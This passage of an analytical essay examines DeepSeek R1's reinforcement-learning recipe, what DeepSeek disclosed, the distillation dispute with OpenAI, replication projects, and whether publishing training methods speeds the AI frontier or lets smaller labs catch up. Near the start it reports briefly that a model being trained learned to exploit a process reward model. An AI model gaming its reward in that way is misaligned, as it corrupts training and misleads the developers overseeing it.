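| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
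| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 70.0 | 24.7 | 87.6 | not reported |

Nearly all of the gain in mathematics came from the first RL run, the part of the recipe that takes the fewest words to describe. The later stages improved the model's coding and made it a usable product, but weakened it somewhat on science questions. R1's recipe was for answering hard questions, not for training agents. Software repair, the task closest to an agent's work, hardly improved until the later stages, and DeepSeek wrote that it still had very little RL data for engineering.

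DeepSeek also reported two techniques that had failed. The first was process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning as well as the final answer. DeepSeek found that steps are hard to define, that an unfinished argument is hard to judge, and that the model being trained learns to exploit the reward model. The second was Monte Carlo tree search, the technique behind the Go program AlphaGo, which explores many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. Text offers far more continuations than a board game, and DeepSeek could not train a good enough model to guide the search. Both techniques were reasonable guesses about how o1 worked. A lab that read about these failures could skip months of experiments, though DeepSeek cautioned that they did not rule the techniques out.

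RL didn't work on DeepSeek's smaller models either. Models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful progress on AIME problems and tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more improved substantially. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, who refereed the Nature paper, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that RL can reinforce only correct attempts, and V3-Base already guessed well enough to produce some. This may also be why nobody had made the obvious idea work in 2022.

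### What DeepSeek disclosed, and when

DeepSeek's January report described the order of the training stages, the algorithm and the types of reward, but left out much of what a team would need to repeat the work. Interconnects called the missing information about training data "absolutely crucial" and asked how DeepSeek had scaled its rewards and built its RL software. DeepSeek supplied some of these details eight months later, when the report went through peer review at Nature.

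| Item | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | R1, R1-Zero and six smaller models, with permission to train on their outputs | The same |
| Problems used for RL | Not described in detail | Counts by subject, but not the problems themselves |
| Examples for imitation | About 800,000, with a rough split | Counts and average lengths by subject, with a few samples |
| Settings | Mostly missing | Learning rates, batch sizes and length limits for several runs |
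| RL software | Not released | Described module by module, but not released |
| Cost | Not given | $294,000 for the training runs |

According to the later version, DeepSeek used only about 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 coding problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. A lab that had assumed it needed millions of problems would have learned that far fewer were enough.

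The cost figure assumes that a chip rents for $2 an hour and covers 101,000 chip-hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating the examples and 41,000 for R1. It leaves out salaries, the earlier experiments on a smaller model, and V3-Base, which cost about another $6 million according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The figure still shows that a lab that already had a strong base model and knew the training method could have afforded to repeat the final runs.

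By September the extra detail was less valuable than it would have been in January, because other groups had already worked out much of it. Kambhampati still thought that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, another referee, told Scientific American that if companies don't share a large part of this process, it becomes very hard to judge whether their systems pose risks.

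### Did DeepSeek discover the method or copy it?

Soon after R1 came out, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, congratulated DeepSeek in a post quoted in *DeepSeek Lemon, It's Wednesday*. He wrote that the paper showed DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" that OpenAI had found. Chen had little reason to exaggerate a competitor's originality, although his remark reminded readers that OpenAI had been first. The post also confirmed that R1's recipe partly resembled o1's, which nobody outside OpenAI could be sure of until then.

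The same week, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had proof DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models to train its own, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said in a television interview that there was "substantial evidence" DeepSeek had done this, but he did not describe the evidence, according to Fortune (2025). AP News' *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* (2025) found that neither Sacks nor OpenAI had disclosed specific evidence.

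Chen's remark is compatible with OpenAI's allegation, since Chen was talking about the method and the allegation was about data. DeepSeek could have worked out the RL procedure independently and still trained on text that OpenAI's models generated.

In its exchanges with Nature's referees, DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that some web pages in V3-Base's training data contained many answers generated by those models, but said it had not added such material on purpose in the final phase of pre-training. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American that the rebuttal was as convincing as one could expect in any publication. Tunstall could not be completely sure, but thought other labs' replications had shown that the recipe worked well enough without OpenAI's outputs.

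The dates support DeepSeek on the narrower question of whether it copied o1. DeepSeek gives V3-Base's knowledge cutoff as July 2024, two months before o1-preview came out. If that is right, the web pages in its training data could have contained answers from GPT-4 but none from o1. OpenAI also hid o1's raw reasoning, so a rival with access to the model could have collected its answers and some summaries but not its chains of thought.

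DeepSeek also tested this with an older model, applying RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, before any o1 output existed. The trained model solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own chat version. On the 2025 exam, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. So RL can produce substantial reasoning ability in a model that has never seen o1's output.

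The public evidence suggests that DeepSeek discovered the method independently, with an unknown amount of indirect help from OpenAI's models. GPT-4's answers may have made V3-Base better at guessing, and RL works only if the model guesses well enough to begin with. R1 also reused some of the general examples from V3's training, which DeepSeek's denial about reasoning examples doesn't cover.

### What the replications reproduced

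Other groups began rebuilding R1 within days. On 25 January, researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology reported that long chains of thought had emerged in a 7-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning on only 8,000 mathematics problems. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng et al., 2025) surveys the projects that followed. They fall into two groups, which are evidence for different things.

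Most of the datasets in the survey come from projects that took R1's outputs and trained smaller models to imitate them. DeepSeek had made its own smaller models this way, and its licence allowed others to do the same. Hugging Face's Open-R1 project, for example, had R1 write two to four solutions to each of 220,000 mathematics problems. The table shows results for models with 32 billion parameters, all of which started from versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

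| Project | Training examples | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own small model | 800,000 | 72.6 |
| AM | 1.4 million | 72.7 |
| Light-R1 | About 79,000 | 73.0 |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1 |

Light-R1 matched DeepSeek's result with a tenth of the data, all of it mathematics, and published its dataset, whereas DeepSeek had not. LIMO performed surprisingly well with 817 carefully chosen problems, though its solutions came from human experts and other models as well as R1.

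These projects don't show that anyone could have rebuilt R1 from its published method, because they all needed R1 itself. They also can't settle the dispute with OpenAI, because a model trained on R1's solutions would have inherited anything R1 had learned from OpenAI's outputs.

The other group of projects repeated the RL. The most informative, *DAPO*, rebuilt the missing parts of the RL recipe. TinyZero, from a group at Berkeley, applied R1-Zero's method to a small model playing a number game. DeepScaleR continued RL on DeepSeek's smallest released model, so it too depended on the weights as well as the paper. Other projects then built on these; the Light-R1 team, for example, used DeepScaleR's model to pick out the hard problems from a set of a million.

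A comparison by DeepSeek suggests that R1's weights and visible reasoning were more useful than its training recipe to small groups with modest budgets. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model with more than 10,000 RL updates, and it scored 47.0 on AIME. Training a model of the same size on R1's solutions produced a score of 72.6 and took far less computing.

The replications fell short of R1 in several ways. They were much smaller. The AM project also trained a 72-billion-parameter model, which scored 76.5, but even this had about a ninth of R1's parameters. Most of the datasets covered mathematics and code, while R1 had also learned science, logic and general conversation. Some projects' scores may also have been inflated by test problems in their training data. Zhang and colleagues found that only Light-R1 and LIMO reported properly checking for such problems, and the Light-R1 team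 found that several public datasets contained some of the problems in MATH-500, another common test. On the 2025 AIME, which was newer, Light-R1 scored 64.3 and LIMO 44.5.

### How long did OpenAI's secrecy last?

R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview, so OpenAI's withholding of its method after September can have delayed DeepSeek by at most that long. The actual delay was probably shorter, because DeepSeek would have needed time even with the full method. The final training runs alone took 278 hours, or about twelve days, and DeepSeek also needed a base model as strong as V3, which it released only in December. A Delay of between a few weeks and four months seems likely.

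OpenAI's silence before the launch may have mattered more. While it was working on Strawberry, rivals had neither the method nor proof that the idea would repay a large investment. Competitors caught up quickly once o1-preview supplied that proof. On this reading, the most valuable information was that the idea worked, and OpenAI revealed it by launching the product, as a company can hardly avoid doing if it wants to sell a model.

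A rival explanation is that base models had only just become good enough. DeepSeek's failures with small models and the arrival of several reasoning models within a few months both suggest this. If so, DeepSeek might have produced something like R1 in early 2025 even if OpenAI had never announced o1. The Qwen2-Math experiment could have helped to decide this, but DeepSeek's description doesn't make clear whether it ran the experiment before o1 came out or only used a base model from before then. One case isn't enough to separate the two explanations, and both are probably partly true.

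Interconnects concluded from R1 that new technical recipes are not usually a lasting advantage, because a proof of concept or a leak tends to spread the knowledge. That fits what happened to well-funded labs with strong base models, but it fits smaller groups less well. They made little visible progress on o1's method between September and January, then produced many models and datasets within a hundred days of R1's release. Sun told Scientific American that almost all of 2025's work on RL for language models might have been inspired by R1 in some way. That is one researcher's impression, but the survey partly supports it.

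An effect on the frontier is much harder to find. In *On DeepSeek's r1*, thezvi judged R1 a notch below o1 and further behind o1 Pro and o3, and OpenAI had announced o3 a month before DeepSeek published anything about R1's training. If Chen was right that DeepSeek had rediscovered ideas OpenAI already had, OpenAI could have learned some engineering from the paper but not the central method. R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens against $60 for o1, which put pressure on OpenAI's prices. R1 also weakened the case for hiding the chain of thought, as a commenter quoted in *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store* observed. This pressure might have made OpenAI work faster, but it might equally have left the company with less to spend, and we can't tell from the chronology alone which effect was larger.

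## Does publishing a training method speed up the frontier?

R1's effect on the frontier is hard to detect, partly because a published method can influence it in three ways. Most directly, a leading developer can read the paper and use the method. Developers further behind can also use it to catch up, which leads the leaders to spend more or release models sooner. Finally, researchers can combine the method with other published ideas and produce something the leaders did not have.

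Adoption can only speed up a leader that lacked the method. Pressure and recombination can also speed up a leader that already had it. A leader that has used the method in secret for a year will still notice its competitors getting closer, and it may have had every ingredient of a new combination without trying it.

### A simple model of adoption

Suppose a method is worth *m* months of progress, so that a lab using it is where it would otherwise have been *m* months later. Someone publishes it *d* months before the leading developers would have found it themselves. For those *d* months, the leaders are *m* months further on than they would have been. After that they would have had the method anyway, and the publication no longer makes a difference. If *q* is the chance that the leaders lacked the method when it came out, then

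expected lead = *q* × *m* months, lasting for *d* months

The numbers in this example are invented. On 1 January, a university group publishes a method worth three months of progress. There is a 40% chance that the leading developers don't already have it, in which case they would have found it themselves on 1 July. If they lack it, a capability they would otherwise have reached on 1 June arrives on 1 March. A capability they would have reached on 1 November still arrives on 1 November, because they would have had the method by then anyway. On average, publication puts the frontier 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 months ahead of where it would have been, for the six months until 1 July.

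No capability can arrive earlier by more than *m* or *d*, whichever is smaller.

Some of the lead can become permanent if progress compounds. A better model can help its developer write the software for the next one, or earn money for more chips. Suppose having the method also makes the leaders' research faster by a fraction *g*. By the date they would have found it themselves, they have done *d* × *g* months of extra research. Without publication, they would need another *d* × *g* ÷ (1 + *g*) months to do that extra research, because by then they would have the method and be working at the faster speed. Publication therefore makes every later capability arrive that much earlier. The table continues the invented example, with *d* at six months.

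| Extra research speed from having the method | Permanent gain if the leaders lacked it | Expected permanent gain at a 40% chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | None |
| 5% | About 9 days | 3 to 4 days |
| 20% | 1 month | About 12 days |

These gains are much smaller than the temporary three-month jump, but they apply to every later capability, including the ones people worry about most. The temporary jump matters only if something dangerous happens during the six months.

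Estimates by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, give some idea of how large *m* can be. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), he wrote that every frontier company regularly finds ways to get the same result with less computing. He estimated that common improvements cut the computing needed by a factor of about 1.2, some by 2 and a rare few by 10. He guessed that together they cut it by a factor of about four each year. At that pace, improvements of these three sizes are worth about 1.6, 6 and 20 months of progress in methods.

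This conversion depends heavily on how fast methods are assumed to improve. In 2020, Amodei's team estimated a factor of only 1.68 a year, which would make halving the computing needed worth 16 months. Labs also buy more chips every year, so their models improve faster than their methods do, and a method is worth fewer months of total progress. If methods improved fourfold a year and a lab's computing also grew fourfold, the same halving would be worth three months.

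Amodei added that companies put such savings into training smarter models instead of spending less. An efficiency method can therefore advance the frontier even if it gives models no new ability by itself.

### What GPT-3's publication did

The most detailed attempt to estimate *d* for a real case is *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier wrote for the research organisation Rethink Priorities in 2022. It covers GPT-3, a text-predicting model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI described in a paper in May 2020. The study is now dated, and it is about pre-training, not RL.

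Cottier examined nine models, including GPT-3. Seven met his definition of "GPT-3-like", which required a model trained to predict text with at least 10²³ computing operations. The other two were weaker but interesting for other reasons. He recorded what each developer had published, estimated its costs and team size, and asked people who had trained large models about his conclusions. He also distinguished between developers that copied GPT-3, those that changed the design slightly, and those that had the same idea independently.

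DeepMind produced a better model, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Meta completed OPT-175B, the first successful deliberate copy of GPT-3, 23 months after the paper. These dates are firm, but most of the study's other figures are estimates with wide intervals.

| Publication decision | Cottier's estimate | 90% interval | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI published the papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws | Without them, 6 months until another developer made the discovery | 1 to 18 months | Computing trends, three researchers' comments, judgement |
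| OpenAI published GPT-3's settings | Saved 8% of the computing needed to copy it | 1 to 20% | One expert's guess and Cottier's own |
| The same | Saved EleutherAI 2 weeks | 0 to 6 weeks | Judgement |
| OpenAI withheld the training code | Cost EleutherAI 2 months | 1 to 6 months | EleutherAI's year of work on its own code |
| The same | Cost Meta 2 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks | A project log covering about 11 weeks |
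| Developers withheld large datasets and the code to process them | Cost EleutherAI 4 weeks | 1 to 10 weeks | EleutherAI's work on its own dataset |
| Others released training code long afterwards | Sped up leading developers by at most 1 month | 90% confidence in this limit | The leaders' own private code |
| Others released the weights of comparable models | Sped up progress on practical tasks by half a month | 0 to 2 months | Judgement |

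EleutherAI is an open research collective that set out to replicate GPT-3 and produced a smaller model, GPT-NeoX-20B. Scaling laws are formulas that predict how a model improves with more computing power, data and parameters.

Cottier's six-month figure is the most important for the frontier. To reach it, he first asked when people should have expected a model of GPT-3's size. Based on the average trend in computing, the answer was June 2022, 25 months after the GPT-3 paper. But individual models often used ten times as much computing as the trend, and allowing for this moved the date to July 2020, only two months after the paper. One researcher guessed that GPT-3 had pushed other labs ahead by about a year. Cottier weighted these three estimates at 30%, 50% and 20%, for an average of about 11 months.

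Cottier then cut the figure to six months, partly because a former Google engineer had told him that GPT-3 was impressive but not surprising, and partly because interest in such models had been growing since 2018. Different weights could easily have doubled or halved the result. He reached the 8% for published settings in a similar way. He averaged an expert's guess of 10% for the cost of finding good settings with his own guess of 35%, giving the expert's three times the weight, and got 16%. He then halved this because other groups' published settings would also have helped.

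Cottier's best guess was that GPT-3 had also sped up Google's and DeepMind's work on larger models by six months. Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind told him that it "did add an organizational push" to work that had already begun. According to Cottier, the two companies already had the engineers, data and chips, and mainly lacked the insight that such models were very useful and that making them larger would predictably improve them. The insight therefore helped the leaders most, while missing code delayed EleutherAI about four times as long as it delayed Meta.

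OpenAI already had GPT-3, so six months is an estimate of how much sooner two close competitors followed, not of how far the frontier moved. To estimate the effect on the frontier, we would need to know whether Gopher was ahead of OpenAI's unpublished work in December 2020, or whether OpenAI hurried because of Gopher.

Cottier also could not tell how much of the push came from the paper. OpenAI had deliberately made the paper dull, and public interest took off only about seven weeks later, when people with access to the model showed it writing working software. News may also have spread between labs before the paper came out. If so, withholding the paper while letting people use the model would have preserved less than six months of OpenAI's lead.

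OpenAI could also have delayed the GPT-3 paper longer. Cottier estimated that OpenAI published it four months later than it could have, and that DeepMind published Gopher nine months later than it could have. He thought both delays had slowed other developers significantly, but did not estimate by how much.

The estimates for code and data are the least likely to apply to training agents. GPT-3's developers could collect text from the web, and Cottier estimated that computing cost about 31 times as much as the raw dataset. An agent needs tasks, tools and graders that someone has to build, so a missing dataset could now delay a group by much more than four weeks. His limit of one month for late code releases is more likely to still apply, since leading developers still have their own software. He made an exception for code with a major improvement that they lack.

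### Do the leaders use outsiders' methods?

Nine days after R1 came out, Mark Zuckerberg said that DeepSeek had advances Meta would "hope to implement in our systems" (Fortune, 2025). His remark doesn't show that any of these advances ended up in a Meta model.

Amodei predicted in the same month that American labs would soon apply any of DeepSeek's efficiency improvements they had not already discovered. In the same essay, he wrote that American companies would match DeepSeek's low costs through their own normal progress. He ran a competitor and was arguing for controls on chip exports to China, so he had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievements. He also thought that DeepSeek's important innovations were in V3, the base model, and that R1 mostly replicated o1. The published ideas he expected American labs to use therefore concerned model design and pre-training efficiency, not RL.

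The scaling study by Khatri and colleagues, much of it done at Meta, is the clearest documented case in RL of researchers at a large American developer using outside methods. They spent a great deal of computing on testing training recipes associated with DeepSeek, ByteDance, MiniMax and the French company Mistral, and adopted individual parts that worked. Mistral had itself adopted an outside method, PipelineRL, which keeps the chips busy by letting the model continue its attempts while the training program updates the weights. The study doesn't show that Meta trained a commercial model with any of these methods.

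If OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had adopted an RL method from DeepSeek or ByteDance, outsiders would probably not know.

### How often do the leaders already know?

Leading developers already knew some methods before they were published. DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling laws, published in 2022, showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Cottier estimated that following the laws cut the computing cost of a model like GPT-3 to about a third. But people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew them before publication, according to Buck and Anders in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), a post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. If so, even this valuable paper gave two of the leading developers little to adopt, although it could have helped many others.

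The post mainly estimated how much more insiders know than outsiders. Buck asked himself how far into the future he would have to see to gain as much useful knowledge as he would from a job at a frontier company. His median guess was 2.5 months, and the company staff he had asked gave similar answers. He counted everything he would learn that might help AI go well, including how companies train their models to behave safely and what unreleased models can do.

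This 2.5 months isn't an estimate of *d*, because Buck was considering what a safety researcher would want to know. He thought algorithms were the least important kind of inside information for that purpose, but a competitor might value them much more. He is also unusually well connected, and his friends at one company often tell him rumours about another. An outsider without such friends would be further behind than he is, and a rival lab might be less far behind.

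Buck wrote that researchers occasionally told him things that looked like leaks of important proprietary information, and that some companies were good at tracking their competitors' work. A leading lab can therefore learn of a method from another leading lab without a paper. This reduces both *q* and *d* for the labs best placed to use the method.

There are exceptions. Buck and Anders think OpenAI had a large lead on RL with chains of thought, and on the discovery that scaling up RL for agents would not be enough for massive gains. Buck had heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about RL with chains of thought. A lab that misjudges its rivals like this could publish a method believing that *q* is close to zero when it is close to one. Buck and Anders suspect there were fewer such secrets by 2026, but expect the gap to widen again if one company pulls ahead by using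 AI to speed up its own research.

### Combining published methods

The study by Khatri and colleagues is also the best example of recombination in RL. They wrote that their final recipe, ScaleRL, integrates existing methods instead of inventing new ones. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose later editions cover this work, traces ScaleRL to two Chinese developers. DeepSeek supplied the underlying GRPO algorithm, and MiniMax supplied CISPO, a rule that limits how strongly any one token can affect the update. ScaleRL came about twenty months after DeepSeek's first paper on GRPO.

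Khatri and colleagues ran most of their experiments on a model with 8 billion parameters. They trained it on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 others held out from training. Their training recipe, ScaleRL, levelled off at a pass rate of 0.61, higher than the four published recipes they compared it with. They also fitted a curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, and the second half followed it closely.

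Some methods in this study that looked better with little computing power fell behind when they had more. A lab that reads about a promising small experiment therefore still has to test whether the method works at its own scale. This makes most RL papers less valuable to leading labs, and makes a study that sorts the good methods from the bad ones unusually valuable. The study's 400,000 GPU-hours would cost $800,000 at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for its chips, and the newer chips used here cost more. A frontier developer can easily afford that, but few university groups can.

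They also removed the parts of ScaleRL one at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours for each test. Removing any one part made little difference to where the pass rate levelled off and mainly reduced efficiency. MiniMax's precision fix had raised that level in an earlier version of the recipe, but it mattered little for the small model once the other parts were in place, though it did help a larger one. So the value of a method depends on what else a lab already has. If two published methods solve the same problem, withholding one may achieve little.

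Khatri and colleagues also tried a mixture of mathematics and code, but left the training of agents to future work. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) later tested forecasts of this type and found that they were reliable up to about twice the computing for mathematics but varied more for coding and planning. The levelling-off also tended to appear only late in training, and most groups can't afford to train that long. A lab would probably find it harder to judge from a small experiment whether a published method for training agents will work at full scale.

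There was a similar build-up in the GPT-3 period. NVIDIA published Megatron-LM, its software for training large language models, in 2019. EleutherAI, Meta, AI21 Labs and the international project behind the BLOOM model all later used it. Cottier called this a "diffusion cascade", in which published tools, datasets, smaller models and details of method accumulate until other developers can build their own version of a closed model. A lab that withholds one paper does not stop this if everyone else keeps publishing.

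The best measurement of how disclosure affects a series of improvements comes from outside AI training. In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) studied how often people set new records in nine datasets, on subjects from superconductors to Formula 1. One dataset came from 19 programming contests on NP-hard problems, for which nobody knows a fast exact method, so contestants compete to find the best approximate one. In the earlier contests, everyone could see the other entries throughout. In later contests, the organisers hid the entries for the first two days.

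Yin and Wang compared these hidden phases with the same stretch of the open contests, and with the open phase that followed in the same contest. Contestants set about 2.3 times as many records when they could see one another's solutions. The within-contest comparison is useful because records usually become rarer as a contest goes on, but here they became more frequent once entries were visible. However, the study was not a randomised experiment, and contestants may have saved their effort for the open phase.

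Yin and Wang explain the difference with a model in which each attempt either starts from scratch or improves one part of the best solution so far. If every attempt started from scratch, the number of records after *n* attempts would grow like ln *n*. If a share *p* of attempts build on the best solution, it grows roughly like *p* × *n* ÷ ln *n*. Going from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 raises ln *n* by only a third but multiplies *n* ÷ ln *n* by 7.5. Hiding the best solution lowers *p*, because most people can then improve only their own weaker work, though the record holder can still improve the best. In closed data-science contests, record holders kept setting records at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's rate fell roughly in proportion to the number of attempts already made.

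Yin and Wang expect frontier AI to follow the same pattern. If they are right, a closed leader keeps improving steadily while its rivals must rely on rarer leaps, and open developers as a group advance faster. But we shouldn't apply the factor of 2.3 to AI, because it is based on the number of records, and a tiny improvement counts as much as a large one. Contestants could also copy a complete working program and test a change at almost no cost. Someone who reads about an RL method may have to rebuild the software and then pay for thousands of GPU-hours, which means far fewer people can make the next improvement.

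Recombining published methods probably matters most to the frontier when many groups can afford to test variations. Many can afford to test reward rules on small models, but far fewer can afford month-long training runs. The effect on the frontier also depends on leading developers using the results, as researchers at Meta did when they assembled ScaleRL.

### Pressure on the leaders

Competition seems to have shortened the time developers keep a finished model to themselves. Buck and Anders point out that OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1 secret for about ten months. They think companies now release models fairly soon after training and testing them, mainly because of competition, and that OpenAI probably couldn't wait seven months today without falling behind. Developers can still hold back a model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos,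 although Anthropic published test results a month after it began using the model internally.

A company can release a model earlier without making progress faster. If OpenAI had released GPT-4 three months sooner, the frontier inside the company would have been the same, and everyone else would have had three more months to study the model. But earlier sales could have paid for more chips, and rivals would have seen sooner what was possible. Releasing sooner can also leave less time for safety tests.

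Competitive pressure can make leading companies train better models sooner only if they were holding something back. Amodei described companies as already spending as much as their finances allowed, because smarter models were so valuable. Such a company could spend little more in response to a rival. The timing of OpenAI's spending fits his description. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in the computing OpenAI used for RL between o1 and o3. OpenAI announced o3 before R1's training method was published, so most of that increase was probably already under way.

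Even a small response could matter because, unlike a lead from adoption, it would not fade. If pressure from a newly competitive rival made the leaders' research 5% faster for six months (again an invented figure), they would do 0.3 months of extra work, and every later capability would arrive about nine days earlier. A rival that caught up with the help of a paper would cause this speedup even if the leaders already knew the method. But the speedup would be due to the paper only if the rival could not have caught up without it.

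## Can smaller labs catch up without published methods?

Labs have at least four ways to get a method, or its benefits, without a paper. They can work it out themselves, hire people who know it, train on a competitor's outputs, or start from a model that someone else has released. How well these work depends on the lab. Well-funded second-tier developers, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai), train their own large models from scratch, which universities and most start-ups can't afford to do.

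### Last year's frontier or today's

For a smaller lab, catching up can mean reaching where the frontier was a year ago or matching the current frontier. A lab that stays six months behind has passed last year's frontier but still doesn't match the current one.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model, in July 2026. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated that American developers had reached K3's level 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier. The post also projected that Moonshot and Z.ai would match Claude Mythos Preview in late December 2026 if their recent trends continued, almost nine months after Anthropic announced it. A trend fitted to all the leading Chinese models gave a gap of 11 months. These projections are less certain than the first estimate because they extrapolate from a few releases and use a score for Mythos Preview converted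 from Anthropic's own index.

People worried about misuse should care a lot about whether smaller labs can match last year's best models, because a model that can find security flaws doesn't become harmless when a better one comes out. Leading developers face pressure mostly from rivals that get close to today's best models.

### How large is the lag?

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the leading model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. The average gap was 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For each day in the period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This test is lenient, because the open model counts as level if it scores higher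 in just 5% of resampled versions of the data. If the open model must actually score higher, the gap is six months. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking ability. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on that attack than a model seven months older that had not been at the frontier in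 cyber skills. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it tested on few networks. The narrowing may not have lasted. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a newer model, GLM-5.3, as six to seven months behind on a separate cyber index.

The choice of tests can matter more than these trends. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. According to CAISI (2026), the model was about two months behind the leading American models based on DeepSeek's own figures, but about eight months behind on CAISI's tests.

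| Test | Public? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | Yes | 81% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Partly | 79% | 46% |

*How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Developers can more easily train on tasks that resemble a public benchmark than on tasks that resemble a hidden one. The paper warned that some of the difference between public and hidden results may arise because the companies that host open models for testers don't always run them well.

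Strong benchmark results at launch can be misleading, as Kimi K3 shows. Amodei said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that ten weeks later Moonshot released K3, which rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly below the newest frontier models at the cyber skills Amodei had described.

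Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, measured how long open models took to match the first closed model of each new kind. They took 8.5 months for reasoning models. For agents, they took 4.8 months counting from Claude Opus 4.5, or 6 months counting from GPT-5.2. The researchers concluded that the time halves with each generation, but three generations and benchmarks they chose themselves are limited evidence for that. They also still preferred Anthropic's Fable 5 for their own work, even though K3 may score higher on their tests. Their result is compatible with the steady gap Epoch AI found, because they measured the time taken to match a fixed model. Followers may be copying each breakthrough faster while the leaders also release new models faster. OpenAI and Anthropic together released a model every 51 days on average in the agent period, compared with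 every 120 days in the reasoning period.

A lag in model quality doesn't reliably show how far behind a lab is in methods. A lab that knew everything OpenAI knows but had a tenth of its chips would still produce a weaker model, so the lag can exaggerate the gap in knowledge. It can also hide a gap, because a lab that trains on a rival's outputs gets some of the benefit of the rival's methods without learning them. Release dates distort the figures too, since labs use some models internally for weeks before announcing them. Open-weight developers are also not always small, since Google and OpenAI have released open-weight models, and Alibaba keeps its best models closed.

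### Rediscovery

DeepSeek's R1 is the best-documented case of a second-tier developer working out a leader's RL method for itself. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Anson Ho, describes a similar case in protein-structure prediction. DeepMind had revealed only the outlines of its AlphaFold 2 system, but within seven months an academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. The team knew some of the main components of AlphaFold 2's design but not the exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it.

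The academics could do this partly because the training needed relatively little computing. Ho estimates that RoseTTAFold took about 1.4 × 10²¹ computing operations. Epoch AI's estimate for R1 is almost 3,000 times higher. A university group may be as able as DeepSeek to guess a method, but it can test its guess only if the test needs little enough computing.

Frontier developers can be faster still. Ho heard a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method about two weeks after o1 was announced, whereas DeepSeek released R1 after 130 days. The comparison is loose because the first figure is for a working method and the second is for a finished product, but it suggests that secrecy delays the best-equipped rivals least.

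Knowing the method is not enough to catch up. Ho notes that a lab that understood a rival's new model on the day of release would still need perhaps three months for a training run, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. Labs also have to find out which of their guesses work. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs. They would be unlikely to do this if they could copy the leaders' results.

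### Hiring

An engineer who changes jobs can tell the new employer what papers leave out, such as which ideas failed and which settings matter, and can answer questions. But the engineer cannot lawfully take the old employer's code, datasets or training environments, so a new hire brings only part of what a lab needs to train agents.

Hiring doesn't clearly favour smaller labs. Ho notes that researchers have moved from OpenAI to Mistral, but leading companies also recruit from their smaller rivals and pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Universities probably lose the most, since their researchers often leave for companies and then publish less.

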